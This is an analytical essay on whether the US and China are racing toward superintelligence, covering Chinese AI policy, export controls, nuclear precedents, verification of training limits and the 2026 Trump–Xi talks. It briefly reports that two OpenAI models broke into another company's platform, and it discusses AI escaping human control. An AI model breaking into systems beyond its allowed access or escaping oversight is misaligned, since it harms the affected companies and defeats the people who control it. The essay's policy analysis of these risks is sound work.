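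Critics of the "fiction" argument reply that China announced its ambitions first. The State Council's 2017 AI plan, released five years before the broad American chip controls, aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In October 2018 Xi ordered China to take "the high ground" in core AI technologies, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts. Transformer itself dates American fears of losing an AI race to the 2017 plan. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already accepted part of this point. They warned that talk of a race could lead to corner-cutting or conflict, but added that it reflected real changes, including China's goal of global leadership.

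So China does not compete in AI merely because Americans say it does. But wanting to lead an industry is different from racing to superintelligence. The 2017 plan's targets included annual sales of more than 1 trillion yuan for core AI businesses by 2030. This doesn't refute Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument if that argument is only about superintelligence.

American talk of a race has not yet produced the one Ó hÉigeartaigh fears, either. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A month later China launched AI Plus, a program meant mostly to get people and firms to use AI.

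The story could also come true in a less visible way, by weakening the people in China who most want to be careful. One remark at one meeting suggests this. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington research institute, told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained at a meeting in Shanghai that summer about the Action Plan's opening line, saying it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar worry among experts at a Cambridge University project, who think the arms-race label's accuracy matters less than its ability to fulfil itself.

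### How Americans responded in an exercise

Predd and colleagues report on six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise in which Washington learns that China is racing to build AGI. The players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. They first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that its AI has crossed what the company considers the threshold for AGI, and asks for government support. According to Rich Girven of RAND, each session lasts two hours, and the wider series of exercises has included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

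Participants often recommended investment in AI and looser energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give laboratories sensitive or even classified data. They wanted the government to be able to check technical claims for itself, and to have a framework for working with AI companies in place before a crisis. They had good reason to question the Chinese programme's timetable, because the Party might not find enough chips even if it decided to spend $200 billion. At the price of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, that sum would pay for the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, nearly three times what Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

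The participants disagreed about how to treat China. Those more worried about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those more worried about AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

The exercise gives the competition argument some support, because news of a Chinese programme made many players want to build faster. But the players had all read the same reports and still disagreed depending on what they feared most, so a president who appointed only advisers with the same main fear would hear only one side.

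The exercise shows much less about Chinese officials. The script fixed Beijing's decision before the session began, and the players had to advise an American president. The exercise also assumes a Chinese sprint, for which there is no public evidence. Some Americans have called for a US push without waiting for a Chinese one. In January 2025, the *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* from SCSP, a policy group linked to the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, urged the government to fund several AGI "moonshots" at once.

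### Companies and provinces that pull the state along

Domestic rivalry can push a government forward even when no foreign threat does. After ChatGPT, Chinese companies and institutes hurried to build their own versions, and a state institute had counted 79 large language models by May 2023. A year later, Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97% during a price war. None of these companies could safely slow down, because the others would have taken its customers and engineers.

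Provinces compete in much the same way. A local official's career depends partly on economic growth, so when Beijing names a favoured industry, dozens of local governments subsidise it at once. Many of the data centres that localities backed in 2023 and 2024 were soon largely idle. Xi complained about this duplication at a conference on cities in July 2025, asking whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

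Xi's question suggests that provincial competition had gone further than he wanted. It also suggests how China could drift towards superintelligence. A province that had paid for a laboratory would want it to keep growing, and the laboratory would want to match its rivals. With each year of investment, officials in Beijing would find the work harder to stop.

But China's leaders have more power over their companies than American presidents have over theirs, as their treatment of Ant showed. Chinese companies also have far less money without the state's help. In the United States, a few companies can raise tens of billions of dollars and build frontier systems without asking the government for anything. So this version of the argument describes the United States better than China, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke suggest in The Wire China. A race among American companies could still affect China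 indirectly, if Beijing responds to the result.

### Did AlphaGo cause China's 2017 plan?

The best-known story about a foreign shock is that of AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind to play the board game go. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, and more than 280 million people in China watched. In May 2017 it beat China's own champion, Ke Jie, in a match that the authorities had banned from being covered live. The State Council published its AI plan less than two months after Ke's defeat. An article from the Hudson Institute, a hawkish research centre in Washington, calls the defeat "galvanizing" and says the government then mobilised the nation to dominate AI.

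The match against Ke Jie cannot have started the plan, because China's science minister had told reporters in March 2017 that officials were already drafting it. The victory over Lee is a more plausible cause, since a three-year national programme for AI followed within about two months. But the State Council had already made AI one of the main fields of its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015, before AlphaGo had beaten a well-known player. Officials therefore already had the idea of promoting AI, and AlphaGo probably made it a higher priority and helped its supporters get money.

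Within days of Lee's defeat, South Korea's government announced a fund of about 1 trillion won (roughly $860 million) for AI. South Korea was not competing for world leadership, yet it also reacted to a foreign company's success, and faster than China did. This supports the claim that competition affects when governments act. But South Korea's goal was to catch up, while China wrote a plan to lead the world.

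### Did export controls cause the drive for Chinese chips?

China's leaders wanted their own chip industry long before Washington tried to cut off their supply. They set up a national chip fund in 2014, with about $20 billion in its first round, and their 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set targets for replacing foreign components. Washington imposed broad export controls on chips in October 2022. Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that by then the United States was both helping American companies pursue AGI and trying to slow China down.

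The controls affected Chinese companies more than the state's aims. Before them, a Chinese AI company had little reason to buy a Huawei chip when it could buy a faster one from Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. The American restrictions gave customers to Chinese chipmakers that the state had already subsidized. This effect began before 2022, because the United States had cut off the telecoms firm ZTE in 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei in 2019.

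*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, and describes how developers responded by building models that need less computing power. An essay in Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls may just as easily have encouraged Chinese innovation as held it back. Both effects are real, but the boost to Chinese chipmakers has not come close to replacing what China lost. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is still under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power.

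Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping has made China's hard-tech rise core to his policy*, makes the stronger claim that foreign blockades have repeatedly forced China to become self-reliant. Liu gives three earlier examples, but in each one China had started working toward self-reliance before the blockade.

| Chinese achievement | Foreign pressure, according to Liu | What China had already done |
|---|---|---|
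| Nuclear weapons and missiles | The Soviet Union withdrew its experts in the 1960s | Mao had decided to build a bomb in 1955 |
| The Beidou navigation satellites | The Taiwan crisis of 1996 | The government had approved the project in 1994 |
| The Tiangong space station | US law kept China out of the International Space Station | A station had been the last stage of a plan since 1992 |

The leaders had already chosen the goals of all three projects, but the pressure may well have made the work more urgent. Chinese scientists, for instance, had to finish the bomb without Soviet help.

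China's response when Washington relaxed its controls is more revealing. When the US offered H200s, Chinese officials restricted imports to protect domestic chipmakers. If American pressure were the only reason for the chip drive, the offer should have weakened it. Officials may have wanted a domestic industry all along. Or they may have reasoned that a country that had cut off their chips once could do so again, in which case the security dilemma had outlasted the restriction that caused it. Their behaviour fits either explanation, or both.

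### What followed ChatGPT and DeepSeek

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the October export controls, so almost any change in Chinese AI policy in 2023 has at least two possible causes. The content of a policy helps to separate them. Buying domestic chips looks like a response to the controls, while the rush to build language models looks like a response to ChatGPT. Softer rules for AI companies could have been a response to either, or to China's weak economy.

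A similar coincidence happened in Washington. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks said R1 showed that revoking it was right. But six months earlier, when few Americans had heard of DeepSeek, Republicans had promised in their platform to revoke the order. R1 gave American leaders a new argument for something they already intended to do.

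DeepSeek's effect in China is a better test of the competition argument. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that Zhipu's GLM-4 in early 2024 and DeepSeek's V3 at the end of that year matched leading Western models. A sprint makes the most sense when the two sides are nearly level, because a little extra effort can decide who wins. If competition decided what governments build, Beijing should have invested heavily in AGI at this point, with both money and chips. Instead, the leaders praised DeepSeek, met its founder and focused on adoption.

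China's leaders may have thought that the companies were doing well enough without a state programme. They may also have doubted that AGI was near, in which case they would have felt little pressure to match it. This is a gap in the competition argument, because the pressure leaders feel from a rival depends on what they believe about that rival. Mythos has since given them a much more worrying example of American progress, but there is still no public sign of a crash programme.

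### The atomic bomb

China's nuclear programme fits the argument better at first. On 15 January 1955 Mao and his senior colleagues decided to build a bomb. The United States had hinted at using nuclear weapons in Korea, and had signed a defence treaty with Taiwan the month before, while Chinese guns were shelling islands that Taiwan held. Mao therefore had ample reason to fear American nuclear weapons when he made the decision. Eisenhower's bluntest threat, that he saw no reason not to use them "as you would use a bullet", came two months later.

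China was one of the poorest countries in the world, and tens of millions of its people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961, but it kept working on nuclear weapons. It tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb 32 months later, in June 1967. The United States had taken more than seven years to get from one to the other. It is hard to imagine any Chinese leader of that time, communist or not, being content to face American threats without a bomb.

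Then China largely stopped competing. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in 1986. China's stayed in the low hundreds for decades, even though Soviet officials had hinted at a nuclear strike during the 1969 border fighting. Elsa Kania (2025) recalls in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* that Mao had dismissed nuclear weapons as "paper tigers". He and his successors thought being able to hit back at a few cities was enough. Poverty and technical problems kept the arsenal small at first, but they can't explain why it was still small in 2015, when China had the world's second-largest economy.

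China's nuclear arsenal has grown quickly since about 2019. The Pentagon counted a little over 200 warheads in 2020, and by 2025 there were about 600. In *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*, the political scientist says the main cause is a change in who influences nuclear strategy inside China. She has found little evidence that the leaders now want to use nuclear weapons first or think that nuclear threats have become more credible. Kania gives more weight to Chinese worries about American missile defences and to the army's ambition to be world-class by mid-century. The United States began deploying those defences in 2004, so they don't explain very well why the expansion came 15 years later. Worse relations with Washington after 2018 might explain the timing.

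A rival's threats pushed China to get the bomb, but its leaders decided how many to have, and for half a century they chose to have far fewer than the Americans and the Soviets. They could do the same with AI, building enough to be safe and leaving the frontier to others. But a few hundred warheads are useful even against a rival with thousands, because each can still destroy a city. If the second-best superintelligence were no protection against the best, there might be no level at which China could safely stop.

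### Other kinds of leverage

Cunningham mainly examines how China found ways to threaten the United States without matching it. In 1996 the American navy sent aircraft carriers towards Taiwan during a crisis, and in 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Beijing believed was deliberate. Both events showed China's leaders that they had few ways to pressure Washington, a problem Cunningham calls a "leverage deficit".

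China's leaders had two obvious remedies. They could threaten to use nuclear weapons first, as NATO had done against a larger Soviet army, or build conventional forces strong enough to win. The nuclear scientist Zhu Guangya doubted that the threat would work on an enemy that could retaliate, and building stronger conventional forces would have taken decades. China instead chose cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons, and accurate conventional missiles, which were quicker to develop and easier to threaten credibly. Cunningham's *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the book that Kania reviews, calls this choice "strategic substitution" and finds that no other state in the same position has given these weapons such a prominent role.

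According to Cunningham, China's leaders carry out the plans they already have until a crisis reveals a leverage deficit. This could explain their calm after ChatGPT, which embarrassed Chinese companies but didn't expose the country to any new threat. It also suggests that their calm would end if, for example, American AI visibly defeated China's defences in a confrontation over Taiwan.

After the Belgrade bombing, Jiang Zemin, then China's top leader, ordered an urgent search for weapons but had no strong views on which to buy. Groups of officers studied the war in Kosovo and recommended options, which Jiang approved. The choice of weapons was therefore not determined by competition, or by the top leader alone. If decisions about AI work the same way, the scientists and generals who draw up the options may matter more than Xi's first reaction to the news.

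If the same pattern held today, China would answer a large American lead with whatever means of pressure was quick and believable. It already has some. Kania mentions Volt Typhoon, an operation in which hackers planted malicious software in American infrastructure. Chinese officials later appeared to acknowledge it to their American counterparts, and linked it to American support for Taiwan. China can also use rare earths to apply pressure. Cunningham also found that the Party's choice of weapons depended partly on how well it could control them, which would count against superintelligence.

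Cunningham thinks AI is not a substitute of this kind, because it is a general-purpose technology that would change all of China's forces at once. If AI gave China a large enough advantage on the battlefield, its leaders might switch to trying to win a conventional war outright. China is also much richer than it was in 1999 and has less need to choose. Kania observes that China now seems to be expanding its nuclear, conventional and newer weapons together. A government that can afford both may match its rival and also look for substitutes.

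Substitution also requires a substitute that works. Cyberattacks and missiles could make up for a weaker navy because American ships, satellites and power grids were vulnerable to them. A superintelligence might shut the hackers out, intercept the missiles and find the submarines. If China's leaders came to expect that, they would have far fewer options than Mao had in 1967, and the competition argument would be much closer to the truth. But if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, they could still decide how much AI is enough.

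## Would China's leaders agree to limits?

China's leaders would probably welcome some limits on AI and reject others, because a badly chosen limit could make China's second place permanent. In 2026 Xi and President Trump met three times, and their governments began talks on AI and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become.

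### What a deal could give China

A limit on capability could stop the American lead from growing suddenly in an intelligence explosion. A deal could also reduce the risk that an American AI escapes control and harms China, which would have had no say in building it. In the game-theory models, the side that is behind has more reason to accept a complete stop than a slowdown.

China might also compete better under a cap. If both countries had models of similar quality, the advantage would go to whichever put them to work faster in factories, robots and public services, which is the aim of China's AI Plus programme.

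Much would depend on what the deal restricted. The entries below are inferences from the two countries' positions, not anything either government has said.

| Limit on both countries | What China would gain | What China would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Humans must approve major military strikes | Less risk of an accidental war | Little, since the Party wants tight control of the army anyway |
| No AI research without human supervision | The American lead couldn't suddenly widen | A shortcut that its own laboratories are pursuing |
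| A cap on the size of each training run | American companies would get less out of their extra chips | Its own largest future models |
| A freeze on total computing power | Less shared danger | Any hope of closing a gap of about seven to one |

China should much prefer a cap on the size of training runs to a freeze on computing power. The United States has seven times as many chips, so under a cap it could train more models than China, but not larger ones. Under a freeze, it would keep its advantage in everything else chips are used for, including research, cyberattacks and running millions of AI workers.

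### Why Beijing might refuse

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere and had inspectors to enforce its rules. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, refused. It would have had to open its territory and stop its programme while the Americans kept their bombs until the system was working. China reacted similarly in 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Beijing called the treaty a fraud and exploded its first bomb the following year. It signed a ban on all nuclear tests only in September 1996, two months after finishing its tests.

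Countries that are behind sometimes accept an inferior position. In 1922 Japan agreed to three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States were each allowed, partly because it couldn't afford a building race against American shipyards. But the ratio caused lasting resentment in the Japanese navy, and Japan abandoned the treaty in the 1930s.

Inspections would be especially awkward for China. Declaring all its chips would mean revealing how many were smuggled, which would help the United States stop the smuggling. Chinese officials would also suspect the inspectors of spying, with some reason, since American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

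Beijing might also see the deal as a trap. The United States could continue its most advanced work in secret, or leave the deal once China had stopped. In 2018 Trump pulled out of the nuclear agreement with Iran, to which China was also a party, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying.

### Signing and cheating

China's leaders could also sign a deal and break it in secret. The Soviet Union did this with the Biological Weapons Convention, which it signed in 1972. Its hidden programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted about two decades, partly because the treaty had no inspections.

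The temptation to cheat would be greater with superintelligence, since a country that cheated might win outright while its rival kept to the limits. To cheat, China would need hidden chips, a site with enough electricity, researchers who kept quiet, and enough time to finish before American spies noticed.

Chips would be the easiest of these. A tenth of the smuggled chips thought to be in China at the end of 2025 would equal about 66,000 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks. In 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report training runs above that size. A site housing these chips would use roughly 90 megawatts and be slightly smaller than Huawei's data centre at Horinger, so it could pass for an ordinary commercial data centre.

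One forbidden training run would be fairly easy to hide. But an effort to reach superintelligence would probably need many runs and thousands of smaller experiments, so more people would learn the secret each year. China's leaders would also have to trust those people with a system that might be more powerful than the army.

### What inspectors could check

Chips would be the easiest thing for inspectors to verify, because only a few factories make advanced ones. Inspectors could compare the factories' records with the serial numbers in declared data centres, and use satellites and electricity records to look for undeclared data centres. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, summarising one proposed deal for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, write that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware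 would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

The remaining 1% still matters. Epoch AI's figures for China imply that the world had AI chips equivalent to very roughly 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. One percent of that would be 200,000 H100s, more than twice the capacity of Horinger.

Inspectors could also check what declared chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Developers would later hand over records of their training runs, and inspectors would repeat small parts to see whether the fingerprints matched. If 1,000 chips out of 100,000 were secretly training a forbidden model, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them.

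Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. Inspectors could enforce the limits on training far more reliably than the limits on research, because ideas are much harder to inspect. A researcher can carry a better algorithm out of the building in their head, and a spy can copy a stolen model onto a few disks. A data centre that answers customers' questions by day could run automated AI researchers on the same chips at night.

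### The meetings in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. According to a Wall Street Journal report in the Greek newspaper To Vima, the two governments agreed to talk about AI safety but were still largely at odds. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful, saying the visit helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* on the summit were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

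The US and China held their first AI talks of Trump's second term in September, just before Xi came to Washington. Biden's officials had held one round with China in Geneva in 2024. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September talks as part of trade consultations, and calls them candid and constructive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, so the two governments could easily trade promises on AI for concessions on tariffs or soybeans.

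Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reports that, hours before meeting Xi on 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. The Chinese accounts of the meeting do not say that. In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says Xi told Trump that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse. But Xi did not ask for a limit on capability, so Trump may have been right that China does not want one.

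Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's fact sheet, which calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says both leaders agreed to use Trump's new term. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms the dialogue and the channel but calls the technology AI throughout.

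The channel's usefulness will depend on details that neither side has announced. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel would also be useless if one side refused to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when the American defence secretary called after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

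ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the third meeting, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It also reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Trump said the same day that he opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two reports are compatible if the guardrails apply only to the US and China, but nobody has published a list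 of them.

The most specific promise came the next day from Bessent, who said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention this promise, the guardrails or the dialogue. It says only that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and it uses "super intelligence" only when reporting what Trump said.

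| Subject | American accounts | Chinese readouts |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| New guardrails | In September, Trump said both sides opposed them | No mention |
| Testing models before release | Bessent expected to exchange methods | No mention |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in November, according to Bessent | No mention |
| Human control of AI in general | Bessent wanted "human judgment firmly in command" | Xi asked for it in September and November |

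China's silence on military decisions matters because it has confirmed such a promise before. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments announced it. Beijing may regard the new understanding as less settled, or may not want to limit its army in public. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It would also be very hard to verify, because an officer who approves an AI's targets every two seconds still counts as involved, and engineers could remove that step with a software update.

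Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The issues left unresolved in Shenzhen include tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi urged countries to set up early-warning and emergency-response systems and to guard against AI that escapes human control. AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026) calls the speech his clearest statement on AI safety so far.

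Most of the speech was about sharing AI. Xi called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" and warned that unequal access could cause "new historical injustices". He promised training and cooperation centres for countries in Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia and the BRICS group of large emerging economies. A Xinhua commentary on *Qiushi*'s website lists his four themes as open development, safety, respect for different civilisations, and better global governance. It also quotes him saying that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo.

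The day before the speech, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 member countries. According to the Xinhua commentary, it is the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, and its purpose is to help developing countries build, use and govern the technology. That purpose would not require a member to stop a dangerous training run. The United States has its own group of 35 countries that support its AI Opportunity Statement, and AsiaOne reports that Kazakhstan is the only country listed in both.

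### What does Beijing want from the talks?

The new organisation is best explained as a bid for influence. Poorer countries mostly want AI they can afford and adapt, and China's free models suit them well. Their support could help China write technical standards and win votes at the UN, and seeking it would not slow China's own laboratories.

Xi may also want to loosen American restrictions. In Washington he said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which in practice would mean fewer export controls. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded that Beijing used the May summit to buy time and head off new tariffs and controls. If so, the tactic has had little success. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again, extending them to chips that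 Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

Xi has asked for openness, which would help China catch up without slowing anyone down. If China's main aim were to hold the United States back, we would expect it to propose a cap on training runs instead, since a cap would constrain the United States most, as the country in the lead.

China's leaders are probably worried about the technology itself to some degree. Xi keeps bringing up loss of control, and neither influence nor export controls easily explains why. He could have courted African governments without mentioning it, and he raised human control again with Trump in both September and November. *Qiushi* has also warned about an intelligence explosion. But the leaders haven't been worried enough to offer a limit that would bind their own companies.

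### Who should slow down first?

In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) says the Chinese authorities think that if Americans fear losing control of their AI, they should slow it down themselves. Rapley doesn't name anyone who holds this view, and adds that Beijing has no intention of slowing its own progress.

Telling the Americans to slow down is a reasonable answer up to a point. American systems are the most advanced, and two OpenAI models broke into another company's platform in July. The leader can also slow down a little and still be ahead. But this answer does not make China safe unless the Americans do slow down. American companies cite Chinese competition as a reason not to, and Chinese laboratories are now working on self-improving AI of their own.

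American hawks argue that Beijing negotiates only because it is behind, so the United States should stay ahead and concede nothing. In November, Bessent both praised the military understanding and said that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Countries have not usually agreed to arms limits just because they were behind. The Soviet Union refused nuclear controls in 1946 and first agreed to limit its missiles in 1972, once it had roughly caught up. China rejected a nuclear test ban in 1963 and signed one in 1996. Since China has never led in AI, nobody knows whether it would stop talking about limits if it did. If the hawks are right that it would, now is the best time for Washington to ask for a binding limit, because China will be less willing later.

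### Would "Plan A" give China a reason to join and stay?

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a detailed proposal for a deal, called "Plan A". Its *AI 2040* announcement presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, calls a joint regulatory system its linchpin. Each country would regulate its own companies, and every other member could check what those companies were doing.

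China would have good reasons to join the plan, which would be much better for it than a race it would probably lose. The plan would let several countries reach similar levels of AI, so that no single project built an overwhelming lead. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would get access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier.

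Plan A also handles cheating better than a complete stop would. If everyone else had stopped, a small secret project would be the only one making progress. Under Plan A, the open projects would keep advancing slowly with far more chips than a secret project would have, and Rodriguez and Cox report that a hidden project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* proposes keeping both sides in the deal by making progress reversible. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power that the other had added since signing. It could do this with kill switches inside the rival's data centres. Alternatively, each country could build its data centres where its rival could strike them without starting a world war, such as Mongolia for American data centres and Canada for Chinese ones.

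Suppose the deal let China build up to America's level of computing power. If the deal then collapsed and both sides lost their new chips, China would be back to a seventh of America's computing power. That would give China a strong reason to stay, but it would also give Washington leverage over China, because the United States would come out of a collapse far ahead. China would keep the algorithms it had learned, so it might still be better off than before it joined.

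Kill switches would be the hardest part for the Party to accept. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in a single chip, and Plan A could put an American off switch in China's newest data centres. Chinese leaders would expect Washington to threaten to use it in a crisis over Taiwan. They already suspended nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to the island. Putting data centres in Canada, an American ally, would do little to reassure them.

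An even bigger obstacle is that Washington might never offer such a deal. Friedman argues that the concessions that would attract Beijing are the ones most likely to make Americans reject the plan, and that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American lead as containment. The November restrictions on rented chips support the first point. Plan A would help Chinese companies catch up, which the United States is still trying to prevent.
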